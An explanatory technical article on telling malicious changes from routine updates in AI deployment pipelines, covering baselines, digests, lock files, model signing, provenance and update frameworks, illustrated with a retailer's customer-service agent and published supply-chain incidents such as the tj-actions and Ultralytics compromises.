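# Telling malicious changes from normal updates in AI pipelines

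## Why a changed component is hard to judge

Software supply-chain security means checking the parts of a system that come from outside the organization running it. AI systems have many such parts. A company that offers a chatbot typically rents a language model from a provider, downloads a second model from a public site, connects tools that other firms operate, and installs open-source packages that strangers maintain. These parts change often, nearly always because their owners are fixing or improving something, but occasionally because an attacker has taken over an account. The company running the system (the deployer) has to notice each change and decide whether to keep it. To do this, it needs a baseline, the recorded state of a component that it has examined and approved.

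### The running example

An online retailer might run a customer-service agent in which a language model reads each customer's message, decides what to do, and calls other software to do it. The model is hosted, meaning that it runs on the provider's computers, and the retailer reaches it through an endpoint (a network address and a model name). A smaller open-weight classifier, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone may download, flags incoming messages that look fraudulent. The hosted model receives a system prompt, a page of standing instructions, before every conversation. Three tools let the agent look up orders, issue refunds and track parcels. The system depends on about a hundred software packages.

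| Part | Who can change it | When a change reaches the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | The provider, and any company that relays the requests | At the next request |
| Open-weight classifier | Anyone who controls the publisher's account on the download site; the retailer's staff | At the next download |
| System prompt | Anyone who can edit the retailer's code or settings | At the next deployment |
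| Tools | The retailer's engineers (orders), a payment company (refunds), a carrier (tracking) | At the next call for a remote tool, at the next installation for a local one |
| Packages | Each package's maintainers, and anyone who steals their credentials | At the next build or installation |

Outsiders can only estimate how often hosted models change. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. The rate ranged from 2.2 a year at the hosting company Fireworks to zero at OpenAI. No provider confirmed a particular change, though Nebius replied that it makes changes regularly. The researchers set a high threshold for counting a shift, so they probably missed smaller ones.

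Publishers of open-weight models release changes more often. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) counted 524,419 changes to the weight files of 52,227 models on Hugging Face, the main public site for such models, or about ten per model. Package authors uploaded more than 3.9 million new files to PyPI, the main Python package index, in 2025, or over ten thousand a day (PyPI, 2025). A single application also often uses more than a hundred packages. In a sample of JavaScript projects, *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) found that the median project listed 11 packages directly and pulled in 150 more that those packages needed.

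Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface that Anthropic introduced in 2024, and a public registry lists the servers that offer these tools. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, found that 51.1% of servers with more than one published version had changed their description, packages or network address between versions. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, found that only 11.9% of registry entries changed within 30 days and three-quarters did not change in 89 days; the most active 5% of servers accounted for 61% of the changes. These results are compatible because Kraishan counted only servers that had already published a second version. Neither study covered the tool definitions (the name, description and input format that describe a tool to a model), because the registry does not hold them. *MCPEvol-Bench*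 (2026) compared the tools themselves and found that developers had modified or withdrawn 54.6% of the original ones by the latest version.

A change to the system prompt can be hard to judge, even though the prompt seems to be the one part the retailer fully controls. *Prompting in the Wild* (2024) found that 59.7% of code changes that touched a prompt were made while developing new features, and 18.9% while fixing bugs. Someone reviewing a prompt change made for a new feature is probably thinking about the feature.

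### Three questions

Engineers often treat as one question three that need different evidence: whether the component has changed, who changed it and with what authority, and whether the new behavior is acceptable.

A digest shows whether a file has changed. It is a short value that a cryptographic hash function computes from the file's contents. SHA-256, a widely used function, produces a 256-bit digest for a file of any size. Changing one character of the file produces an entirely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same one. So the retailer can record the classifier's digest when it approves the classifier, then recompute it at every start and compare the two. The comparison also detects differences that don't matter, such as stray spaces. Bharti once recomputed the digests of 781 registry descriptions without stripping the stray spaces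 that the original program had removed, and got 34 false reports of change.

A version number is a much weaker record because it is only a label. *ProbeID* (2026) describes an experiment that replayed identical calls to tools on 16 MCP servers for 77 days. Seven tools began answering differently while every server's recorded version stayed the same. An eighth appeared to change, but the cause was on the researchers' own machine. The retailer's parcel-tracking tool could easily change without a new version number, because most of it runs at the carrier.

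To learn who approved a file, the deployer needs a signature. The publisher keeps a private key secret and gives out a matching public key. It computes the file's digest and signs it with the private key. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, but nobody can make a valid one without the private key. The model-signing tool in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* checks a signature against an expected identity. The user supplies the model's files, the signature, the identity that should have signed, and the login service that confirms that identity.

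A valid signature shows that the holder of a key or identity approved exactly these bytes, but not that the holder had the authority to approve them. A thief with the key can produce valid signatures, and so can an employee acting without permission. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of three incidents with its Grok chatbot's system prompt in 2025, according to Chauvin and colleagues. An attacker may also tamper with a component before it is signed, for example by altering the training code, and the publisher may then sign the result in good faith. In *Machine learning models have a supply chain problem*, Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues identify eight points of attack between a producer's source and the user, including the source repository, the build or training process, the registry and the dependencies.

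A changed component often has no signature to check. Kraishan found 370 MCP servers that had kept their registry name while moving to a different host. He thinks most were routine migrations, but neither the registry nor a user's software can distinguish a migration from a takeover.

Whether the new behavior is acceptable depends on what the deployer uses the component for. The retailer may need every refund request in a strict machine-readable format, but a provider improving its model's general writing has no reason to test for that. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) therefore argues that deployers must write down their own requirements and test each update against them.

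### When the answers come apart

In January 2024, the delivery company DPD's chatbot swore at a customer. Fortune (2024) quotes the company's explanation: "An error occurred after a system update yesterday." DPD immediately switched off the AI part. By DPD's account, the update was its own, so checking who had made it would not have revealed a problem. The same check would also have passed the April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users. OpenAI released that update itself after favorable tests, then withdrew it.

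The reverse happened to Cline, an AI coding assistant, on February 17, 2026. Someone used a stolen publishing token to release version 2.3.0 of its command-line program on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. According to GitLab's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), the release differed from the previous legitimate one by a single added line, which made the installer also fetch openclaw, an unrelated and non-malicious package. The program itself was unchanged, so a tester who ran it would have found nothing wrong. The maintainers took almost eight hours to publish a corrected version.

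That added line installed the latest version of openclaw available at the time, so a harmless result one day gave little assurance about the next. Researchers at the security firm SafeDep had demonstrated the danger a month earlier, as *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes. An author publishes a clean script that names a package without fixing its version. Reviewers approve the script because no malicious code exists yet. Later, an attacker publishes a malicious version of the package, and the next run installs it even though the script has not changed.

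An accident can also look like an attack. On November 18, 2025, engineers at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, changed the permissions on a database. A program queried that database every five minutes to build a file for the machine-learning model that detects bots. After the change, the query returned duplicate rows, the file doubled in size and passed a limit of 200 entries, and the software that routed traffic crashed. Because the engineers were updating the database gradually, some runs produced a good file and others a bad one, so the network repeatedly recovered and failed. Cloudflare's separately hosted status page went down at the same time, by coincidence. Cloudflare (2025) reports that its staff first suspected a large attack.

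They ended the main outage by stopping production of new files and restoring an earlier, good one. They needed to know which component had gone wrong, but not whether anyone meant harm. A recorded baseline is useful for the same reason, since a deployer can return to it without first knowing who caused the problem.

### Judging a model from its answers

The retailer cannot compute a digest of the hosted model, because it never holds the file. It sees only answers, and answers vary even when nothing has changed. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token $i$ in its vocabulary a score $z_i$, converts the scores to probabilities, and draws the next token at random according to them:

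$$P(i,T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how often the draw picks lower-scoring tokens. Suppose the only possible tokens were "refund", "replacement" and "credit", with scores 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1 their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%, so about a third of identical requests would get something other than "refund". At temperature 0.5 the probability of "refund" rises to 87%. Lowering the temperature further does not remove all variation, because the scores themselves fluctuate slightly. As Chauvin and colleagues explain, the provider processes requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch affect the arithmetic; successive requests may also run on different hardware.

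One odd answer is weak evidence that a component has changed. Chishti and colleagues report that a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed all their tests one day and failed one the next, and they suggest a silent change at the provider. But they ran each prompt only three to five times and saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another, so chance could also explain the failure.

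A statistical test deals with this by measuring how surprising the new answers would be if nothing had changed. Its false-alarm rate is how often it flags a case where nothing is wrong, and its power is how often it flags a real change.

Suppose the hosted model normally gets the refund format wrong in 10% of replies. The retailer sends 100 test requests and raises an alarm at 16 or more errors. If nothing has changed, the test gives a false alarm about 4% of the time. It catches a doubling of the true error rate to 20% about 87% of the time, but a rise to 12% only about one time in seven. Raising the threshold to 20 errors cuts false alarms to about 0.2%, but the test then catches a doubled error rate only 54% of the time. To reduce both false alarms and missed changes, the retailer needs more test requests or more informative ones.

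If the retailer runs a test with a 4% false-alarm rate every day, it will get about fifteen false alarms a year, against perhaps one real change if its endpoint resembles the average in Chauvin and colleagues' data. Most alarms would be false even though the test is decent. Kraishan found a similar problem with a scanner that searched the code of MCP servers for security flaws. When he checked 294 of its findings by hand, 56% were real, and for one class of flaw only 7 of 42 were.

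Even a correct alarm doesn't identify the cause of a shift. Chishti and colleagues list ordinary randomness, new weights, a revised safety policy and a change in the serving system as possible causes. An attacker's modification could look the same from outside.

### The deployer's dilemma

One response is to pin a component, that is, fix it to one exact version so that the system refuses or reports any other. But old versions have flaws, and those flaws become public. A simulation by He and colleagues covered about a year of package updates for 20,000 JavaScript projects, once under the projects' own version rules and once with every directly named package pinned and nobody updating by hand. Pinning raised the average number of packages with known vulnerabilities from 2.13 to 2.70 per project. It also gave little protection. The median number of dependencies that could still update automatically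 fell only from 65 to 60, because the pinned packages brought in others under their own version rules.

Fixes mostly arrive through the routine updates that a cautious deployer might switch off. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026), a study of Java packages, found that projects adopted repaired releases through routine updates rather than in response to the vulnerability. The median delay was 10.4 days for projects with automated version updates and 110.6 days for those without. Projects that automate updates may also be better run in other ways, so automation may not explain the whole gap.

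Accepting everything has the opposite fault of letting malicious changes in. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* that attackers publish malicious code as an ordinary new release, and the projects that update fastest get it first. They add that such releases are rarer than accidental flaws but can do damage immediately, while many flaws are hard to exploit. Some projects now compromise by waiting before they update, which helps only if somebody else examines the release in the meantime. Among the early adopters in the study, seven days was by far the most common delay.

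The retailer may not get to choose whether to accept updates to the hosted model. A provider can update the weights, the safety rules or the serving system behind an unchanged endpoint, and the retailer's next request goes to the new version.

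## Recording the baseline

Engineers usually keep a baseline as a manifest, a file with one entry for each part of the system. A useful entry gives the part's source, the date of approval, an identifier that can belong to only one version, and enough detail for a program to check the part later. The identifier causes most of the difficulty, because people refer to models and packages by name, and whoever controls a name can attach it to something else.

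### Why a name is not enough

Hugging Face identifies a model by its owner's account name and a title, in the form Author/ModelName. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), of the security firm Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 research group, report in *Model Namespace Reuse* that when an owner deletes an account, anyone can register the account name again and publish a different model at the old address. Programs that ask for the model by name then download the new one.

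The substitution is hardest to notice after a model has moved between companies. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so users don't need to edit their code. If the old owner then deletes the empty account and an attacker registers its name, the redirect stops working and the same request returns the attacker's model, with no interruption for users. When an owner deletes an account without transferring the model first, downloads fail until someone registers the name again, which gives users some warning.

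Saraf and Balassiano tried this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, cloud services that let customers deploy models from Hugging Face. Both services still offered models listed under abandoned owner names. For each service, the researchers registered one of these names, uploaded a model containing hidden code, and deployed it, which gave them access to the environment that served the model. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to reclaimable names. Google now scans its catalog daily for models with missing owners and blocks their deployment, though a model would presumably get through if someone re-registered its owner's name between scans.

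Version numbers have the same weakness. Git, which most developers use to store code and Hugging Face uses to store models, records each saved state as a commit and lets people label commits with tags such as v45.0.7. Someone with enough access to the repository can move a tag to another commit. In March 2025 an attacker did this to tj-actions/changed-files, a script that many projects on GitHub run during automated builds. According to Unit 42, the attacker disguised a malicious commit as the work of a bot that updates dependencies. The commit went into one of the real bot's proposed changes, which the project merged automatically, and the attacker then pointed the existing tags at it. NVD's *CVE-2025-30066 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists tags v1 through v45.0.7 as affected.

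The malicious code copied secrets from the build machine's memory into the build logs, which anyone could read if they were public. According to GitHub's advisory, republished by Ecosyste.ms, over 23,000 repositories were affected. Projects that referenced the tag v45.0.7 ran the malicious code without any change to their own code, while projects that referenced the original commit behind that tag kept running the old version.

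In *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) told organizations to find every project that had used the script during a three-and-a-half-day period and to replace any exposed keys. A team that had recorded only the tag could not tell from its records which code each build had run.

### Model files

A commit identifier is much harder to reassign, because Git computes it from the contents of the files and the identifier of the previous commit. If the retailer had requested its classifier by commit, an attacker who took over the publisher's abandoned name could not have substituted another model. The download would have failed, or it would have returned the approved files if the attacker had copied the original repository.

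According to Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub*, the download functions fetch the latest version on the main branch unless the caller specifies a revision, which can be a branch, a tag or a commit. Bandit, a scanner for Python code, has a rule, *B615*, that flags downloads that specify no revision or specify only "main" or "v1.0.0". Hugging Face requires the full commit identifier. The common seven-character abbreviation has only about 268 million possible values, so an attacker could generate commits until one matched.

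For the fraud classifier, the retailer could proceed as follows:

1. Look up the commit that the main branch currently points to.
2. Download the whole repository at that commit into storage the retailer controls.
3. Compute a SHA-256 digest of every file and write the digests into the manifest with the commit.
4. Test the model, and from then on load it only from the stored copy.

Even with the commit on record, the file digests let the retailer check its own copy if the repository disappears and detect files that someone alters after the download. They also use a stronger function than SHA-1, which produces Git's usual 40-character identifiers. In 2017, researchers constructed two different files with the same SHA-1 value. Loading from the stored copy also avoids a problem with the usual loading function, which does not hold every download to a single commit, according to a reply in the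 Hugging Face forum discussion *Purpose of commit_hash in PreTrainedModel.from_pretrained*.

The weights are only some of the files that determine what a model does. A tokenizer splits text into tokens and gives each a number, so the same weights receive different input if the tokenizer changes. A chat template, which conversational models need, is a short program that combines the instructions and messages into one text with markers between them. Generation settings include the default temperature. The configuration file describes the model's structure and often its numerical precision. Hugging Face's *Loading models* explains that the Transformers library, which many developers use to run models, normally reads the precision from this file. Someone could change the model's scores slightly by editing that one line, without changing the weights.

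Some repositories also contain code that runs when the model loads, and Hugging Face advises loading these models from a specific commit. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated remote code execution in huggingface transformers via config injection* describes a flaw that could let a crafted configuration file run code in versions of Transformers before 5.3.0, even for users who had not allowed custom code. So the manifest needs the configuration file's digest and the version of the library that reads it.

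The check should reject unlisted files as well as verify the listed ones, because an added file can change the model. When Transformers finds weights in the safetensors format, it loads them instead of weights in the older pickle format. If the approved repository held only pickle weights, an attacker with access to the folder could add a safetensors file and change the model while every recorded digest still matched. Hugging Face's `hf cache verify` command compares local files with the checksums on its site, but it only warns about missing or extra files unless the user sets two options that turn the warnings into errors.

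### Packages, containers and prompts

A lock file does the same job for packages by listing every package the system installs, including those that other packages require, with an exact version and usually a digest for each. This is stricter than the pinning that He and colleagues simulated, which fixed only the packages a project named directly. Python's installer, pip, has a mode that refuses any package without a matching digest. A Python release often has separate files for different operating systems, so its entry may hold several digests, and pip accepts a file that matches any of them. For JavaScript, the command `npm ci` installs what the lock file lists and stops if that conflicts with the project's own requirements, whereas `npm install` can rewrite the lock file.

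A lock file does not cover anything that a package's own scripts download. If the retailer had locked Cline's altered release, the lock file would have contained a correct digest for Cline and no entry for openclaw.

Many deployers run their software in containers. A container image packs a program with the system files it needs, and its tag can move just as a Git tag can. The image's digest covers all the files inside, so one value fixes the system libraries, the Python version and the installed packages. The digest does not cover files that the program fetches after it starts, which often include the model. Saraf and Balassiano found reclaimable model names in default settings and example notebooks, where a deployer might not think to look.

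The retailer keeps its system prompt in Git, so the commit and file path identify it. Software often inserts the date or the customer's name into a prompt. The manifest should then identify both the template and the code that fills it in. Some companies also let staff edit prompts through a settings page. These edits create no commit, so the deployer needs a digest of the text the system loads.

### Hosted models and test results

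For a hosted model, the most exact identifier is usually the model ID that the provider reports, though providers differ in what they promise about an ID. Anthropic's *Get a Model* documents a request that accepts an alias (a name the provider may point to a newer version) and returns a model ID, along with the release date, size limits and supported features, but no digest of the weights. The full reply is worth saving because a later difference in any field is an easy-to-check sign that something has changed.

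The same entry should include the request parameters, such as the temperature, the maximum answer length, the available tools, and any optional features the request turns on. Some models also have a setting for how much effort to spend on an answer; Anthropic's documentation lists five levels for Claude Opus 5. The retailer should also record the settings it leaves at their defaults, because the provider could change a default.

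Since no digest fixes the model's behavior, the retailer also needs test results from the day it approved the model. A score alone is of little use later, because anyone repeating the test needs the same questions, request parameters, number of repetitions and scoring program. The retailer should also keep the individual answers so it can rescore them if it finds a mistake in the scoring program.

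It makes sense to use far more test requests for the baseline than for each daily check, because a small baseline gives an imprecise estimate of the normal error rate. The alarm threshold in the earlier example, 16 errors in 100 requests, was based on a normal error rate of 10%. If the retailer had estimated that rate from a single run of 100 requests with 10 errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 18%. If it were 15%, the alarm would go off on about 43% of days when nothing was wrong. With 100 errors in 1,000 requests, the plausible range narrows to between 8% and 12%.

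### What a bill of materials covers

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a standard, machine-readable inventory of a product's components. Producers give it to customers mainly so that customers can check whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. The two widely used formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have fields for AI. SPDX 3 has separate profiles for models and datasets, and CycloneDX can attach a model card, a structured description of a model's design, data and performance.

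Official guidance has moved closer to what a baseline needs. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), written with agencies from other countries, adds a digest for each component to the 2021 list. Under this guidance, an SBOM should include indirect dependencies, and the producer should issue a new one with every release. If a value is missing, the author must state whether it is unknown or withheld. The guidance adds no elements specific to AI, and it lets authors leave out files that are not code, such as system prompts.

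The AI elements come from the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), whose voluntary guidelines add to the general list. These elements cover models, datasets, infrastructure, security measures and performance, among other things. The entry for a model includes its name, identifier, version, producer, training methods and digest. Much of this information helps a buyer assess a model but does not help detect that it has been replaced.

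The digest matters most for that purpose, but the guidelines define it loosely. They suggest a digest of "the weights or model file or other model related artifacts", so an author could record the weights and omit the tokenizer. If the author has no access to the file, as with a hosted model, the author is supposed to enter "unknown". The guidelines also have no element for system prompts, tool definitions, chat templates or request parameters. For example, the retailer could list its refund tool as a dependency but would have no standard place to record the tool description given to the model.

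An SBOM is therefore a good source for the package and model entries of a manifest, but the retailer has to add the rest. It could put them in custom fields in the SBOM, which both formats allow, or in a separate file that refers to the SBOM by digest. Either way, it should check the SBOM's contents, since a signature alone doesn't confirm that they are accurate and complete, as CISA notes.

### A manifest for the retailer

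The retailer's manifest might look like this, with invented values that the table shortens to save space.

| Part | What the manifest records | Does a digest fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud classifier | Repository `acme/fraud-small`, commit `7be1…`; SHA-256 of every file; score above which the agent flags a message: 0.8 | Yes |
| Agent software | Container image `sha256:41d0…` | Yes |
| Packages | Lock file `sha256:c93a…`, covering about a hundred packages | Yes |
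| System prompt | Commit `e20f…`, path `prompts/service.txt`, SHA-256 of the text | Yes |
| Order-lookup tool | Commit and container digest; digest of the tool definition | The program, yes; the order data, no |
| Refund tool | Payment company's address and reported version; digest of the tool definition; sample answers | Only the definition |
| Tracking tool | Carrier's address and reported version; digests of the local program and the tool definition; sample answers | Only the local program and the definition |
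| Hosted model | Provider, endpoint, model ID, date of lookup, saved reply, all request parameters | No |
| Test results | Digests of the questions, answers and scoring program; number of repetitions; date | The record, yes; the model's future behavior, no |

The first entry includes the flagging threshold because the retailer could change which messages the classifier flags by changing the threshold alone, without changing the model. The manifest should also identify the program that computes the digests, because a tool definition sent over the network can easily pick up stray spaces like those that caused Bharti's false reports.

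Each time it starts, a program can recompute the digests of everything the retailer holds and stop if one differs. It has to request the two remote tool definitions again before it can compare them. The retailer can check the code behind those tools and the hosted model only by comparing reported versions and repeating its tests. Each of these entries needs a date and a schedule for rechecking, because what was observed one day may change the next.

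The retailer should store the approved files as well as their digests. A digest lets it reject a changed file but not recover the old one, which the publisher may have deleted by the time the retailer needs it. Saraf and Balassiano recommend scanning any model that a production system depends on and then keeping a copy. The retailer can't copy the hosted model, so it might name a second approved model in the manifest and keep test results for that one too.

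The manifest also needs protection, because someone who can edit both a file and its recorded digest can make them match. The retailer should sign the manifest and store it where the machines that run the agent can read but not modify it.

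## Signed artifacts: checking who published a model or package

The retailer can use the digests in its manifest to refuse any classifier it has not approved, but the publisher's own next release will fail that check just as an attacker's files would. *Signing is for the bad days* (Nesbitt, 2026) adds that a digest in a lock file shows that the bytes have not changed since someone locked them, but not that they were the right bytes in the first place. A signature helps with both problems because it ties the files to a publisher, who can stay the same while the files change.

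*Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (Kalu and Davis, 2025) argues that a registry's own security controls stop protecting a file once it passes through a mirror, a company proxy or a second host. The publisher's signature stays with the file, so a user can check the signature wherever the file came from.

### Signing and checking a model

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, publishes a format for signing models, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). As Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, one signature covers all of a model's files. The publisher's software works as follows:

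1. Compute a digest of every file in the model's folder, including the tokenizer and the configuration.
2. List each file's path and digest. OMS calls this list a manifest, though it covers only one model, whereas the retailer's manifest covers a whole system.
3. Sign the list.
4. Save the list, the signature and the material for checking it in one small file, the bundle, and distribute that file with the model.

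*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing a model's files together rather than separately. With separate signatures, an attacker could pair new weights with an old tokenizer, and every file would still pass verification. The same method works for any model format because the signature bundle is kept outside the model files. For extremely large files, the software can compute digests of separate pieces in parallel.

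To check the model, the retailer has to know whose signature to expect. IBM's *Signature verification*, a guide for users of its Granite models, gives the expected identity as Granite.Preview@ibm.com and names IBM's login service as the authority that confirms it. The tool checks that this identity signed the bundle, recomputes the digests of the downloaded files, and compares them with the signed list. The check fails if they differ, so it would catch a safetensors file added to displace approved pickle weights.

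The retailer needs to know whose signature to expect, because anyone can sign a model under their own name. It should get that identity from somewhere other than the download page, since an attacker who controls the page can change the instructions along with the model. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells users to download the model, the signature and the public certificate from NGC, NVIDIA's model catalog. Anyone who took control of NGC could presumably replace all three with a matching set. A retailer that saved the certificate when it first approved a model would notice the substitution.

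### Short-lived certificates and a public log

Publishers can use OMS with an ordinary private key, but they have to guard the key for as long as they use it. If a thief copies it, the owner may not find out for a long time, because the thief can sign files on their own computer without leaving a public trace.

Sigstore replaces the long-lived key with one that exists for a single signature:

1. The publisher's software creates a new pair of keys.
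2. The publisher logs in through a service such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft, which issues a short-lived token confirming the publisher's identity.
3. Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the new public key to that identity. The certificate is valid for about ten minutes.
4. The software signs the list of digests and discards the private key.
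5. Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log, records the signature and certificate. It returns a proof that the entry is in the log, and the software adds this proof to the bundle.

An automated build can do the same without a person. For example, GitHub vouches for a workflow, which is a file of build instructions in a project's repository. The certificate then identifies the repository, the workflow and the branch or tag.

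A user can check the signature years after the certificate has expired, because the publisher only had to sign while the certificate was valid, and the log's timestamp shows whether they did.

Rekor's proof is short even though the log is long. The log computes a digest of each entry, then joins the digests in pairs and computes a digest of each pair, and repeats this until one value, the root, remains:

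$$h_{\text{parent}} = H(h_{\text{left}} \,\|\, h_{\text{right}})$$

Here $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means joining two digests end to end. To prove that an entry is present, the log supplies the neighboring digest at each level, and the user's software recomputes the root. For $n$ entries this takes about $\log_2 n$ digests, or 30 for a billion entries. If the log's operator altered an old entry, the root would change, and anyone who had kept an earlier root could detect the alteration.

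Someone who takes over a publisher's account can still get a certificate and sign a malicious model, but doing so leaves a public entry in the log under the publisher's name. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation for the signing tool, advises publishers to watch the log for entries they did not make. The retailer can't do this for them because it doesn't know which signatures the publisher intended.

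Short-lived certificates also depend on Sigstore's software working correctly. In *No, not RSA-2048*, the security company Chainguard describes a flaw it found that could turn one stolen login token into permanent signing access. Publishers who don't want to use the public service can run a private copy of Sigstore or keep using ordinary keys, though ordinary keys bring back the risk of undetected theft.

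### Accepting a new version from a known publisher

The retailer can add the expected identity and login service to the classifier's entry in its manifest. When it downloads the model again, it checks both the digests and the signature:

| Digests match the baseline? | Valid signature from the expected identity? | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The approved version | Use it |
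| No | Yes | Another model or version that the publisher signed | Keep running the stored copy and test the new files |
| No | No | Tampering, a damaged download, or a publisher that has changed how it signs | Reject the files and ask the publisher |
| Yes | No | The approved files with a lost or damaged signature | Keep running the stored copy and find out why |

An ordinary update falls in the second row. Because of the signature, the retailer doesn't have to investigate every new version as a possible break-in, but it still has to test whether the new classifier catches fraud as well as the old one.

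If an automated workflow signs each release from a version tag, the tag becomes part of the signing identity. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* gives an example and tells users to enter the exact identity from the original signing. A retailer that did so would reject the next release, because its tag would be different. The retailer needs a rule that fixes the repository and workflow but allows the version tag to change. A rule that accepted any workflow in the repository would also accept a signature from a test workflow, which more people may be able to trigger.

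A publisher may change its identity for a legitimate reason, such as a move to another repository. The retailer should confirm the change through a separate channel and approve the new identity as carefully as it would a new supplier.

### How the artifact was made

A signature on a list of digests identifies the signer but doesn't show how the signer got the files. For that, the retailer needs provenance, a signed record of the source, process and machine that produced them. CoSAI treats both as claims by a named party, A. The signature is A's claim that a model has a certain digest, and provenance is A's claim that a certain process made the model from certain inputs. The user first decides whether to believe A, then checks the signature, and knows whom to stop trusting if A turns out to have lied.

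Most tools write such claims in a format from the in-toto project. An in-toto statement lists the digests of the files it covers, followed by the claim's type and content. OMS uses this format for its list of digests. Provenance claims usually follow SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework for grading how well a build resists tampering. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), a SLSA provenance record includes the builder's identity, the build instructions, the parameters, the environment variables and the digests of dependencies. For the fraud classifier, the record could include the commit of the training code, the settings, and the digests of the training data and any model the publisher started from.

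SLSA's original scheme had four levels. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) describes them as running from basic build provenance to two-person review and hermetic builds, which can use only inputs declared in advance. Since version 1.0, in 2023, SLSA has had three levels for builds:

- Level 1 requires only that provenance exists.
- Level 2 requires a hosted build service to generate and sign the provenance.
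- Level 3 requires that service to isolate builds from one another and keep its signing key out of reach of the build's own steps.

With provenance, the retailer can notice that a new release came from an unfamiliar repository or from someone's laptop. But the record can be accurate even if the process it describes was bad. For example, it can include the correct digest of a poisoned dataset, and the digest won't show that the data was poisoned. Google (2025) says that model signing's guarantee assumes trustworthy training infrastructure, and the same is true of provenance.

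The value of a package signature depends heavily on who built the file. Nesbitt's *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (2026) contrasts Debian with programming-language registries. Debian, a Linux distribution, builds packages from source on its own machines before signing them, while the registries let anyone with an account upload a file built anywhere. If one of these registries signs the file, the signature shows only that the download matches the upload. A release uploaded by a thief with a stolen token gets the same registry signature as a genuine one.

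PyPI and some other registries offer trusted publishing. A project tells the registry which workflow may upload its releases, and that workflow gets a short-lived credential for each upload instead of keeping a permanent token. PyPI also publishes a signed attestation of which workflow uploaded each file. As Nesbitt notes, trusted publishing makes the workflow itself the credential, so anyone who compromises it can publish a malicious release.

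### Old versions with valid signatures

Suppose version 7 of the classifier has a serious flaw and version 8 fixes it. An attacker who controls the download site could offer version 7 again with its original signature. The check would pass because the publisher did sign those files. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, notes that model signing has this weakness because any model that the trusted identity has ever signed will pass. The attacker could also substitute a different signed model from the same publisher, or hide version 8 so that users think version 7 is the latest.

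The Update Framework (TUF), which Justin Cappos built for software updates, deals with these attacks by adding signed statements about which version is current. A TUF repository publishes four kinds of signed file:

- The root file lists the keys that may sign each of the others, and how many signatures each needs.
- The targets file lists the available downloads and their digests.
- The snapshot file gives the current version number of the targets file.
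- The timestamp file gives the version number and usually the digest of the current snapshot, and expires soon, often within a day or a week.

The user's software starts with the timestamp. It rejects a timestamp that has expired or has a lower version number than the last one it accepted. It then follows the version numbers and digests to the snapshot, the targets file and the download. If the attacker brings back the old listing for version 7, a computer that has received the listing for version 8 rejects it. A computer that has never received either listing rejects the old timestamp once it expires.

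TUF limits how long a hostile site can hide an update, though it can't force the site to deliver one. If the timestamp expires after one day, the attacker can serve an old listing for at most a day before users get an error. Someone who steals the timestamp key can hide updates for longer by signing new timestamps for an old snapshot. They still can't add a malicious file, because that requires a signature from the targets key, which repositories usually keep offline.

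Sigstore's software uses TUF to fetch the keys it needs for checking signatures, but that doesn't show whether a particular model is the latest version. OMS signatures have no expiry date. Kliukovkin has proposed that KServe, a widely used system for running models, check the model's name and, where possible, its version, as well as the signer. He leaves open how to detect withheld versions. In the meantime, the retailer could refuse any version older than the one in its manifest and compare what the download site offers with the publisher's announcements elsewhere.

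### The Ultralytics compromise

In December 2024, attackers published four malicious versions of Ultralytics, a Python AI library, on PyPI. The library had almost 60 million downloads by then, according to Schneier in *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack*. The first malicious version contained code that downloaded a cryptocurrency miner. The project was already using trusted publishing, so the attack is a good test of what signed evidence can do.

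PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) divides the attack into two rounds. In the first, the attackers exploited a flaw in the project's automated workflows on GitHub rather than stealing a publishing credential. They tampered with the cache, a store of files that one build saves for later builds to reuse. The project's real release workflow then built the package using the tampered files from the cache and uploaded it. The resulting attestations were genuine and correctly identified the project's workflow, because that workflow had published the malicious versions.

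A retailer that accepted any release signed by the Ultralytics workflow would have accepted these two versions. Reading the source code would not have helped, because the attackers changed the files during the build. Someone who rebuilt the package from source without the cache could have found the difference. A builder that met SLSA Level 3 should have stopped the attack, because that level forbids one build from planting false entries in a cache that another build uses.

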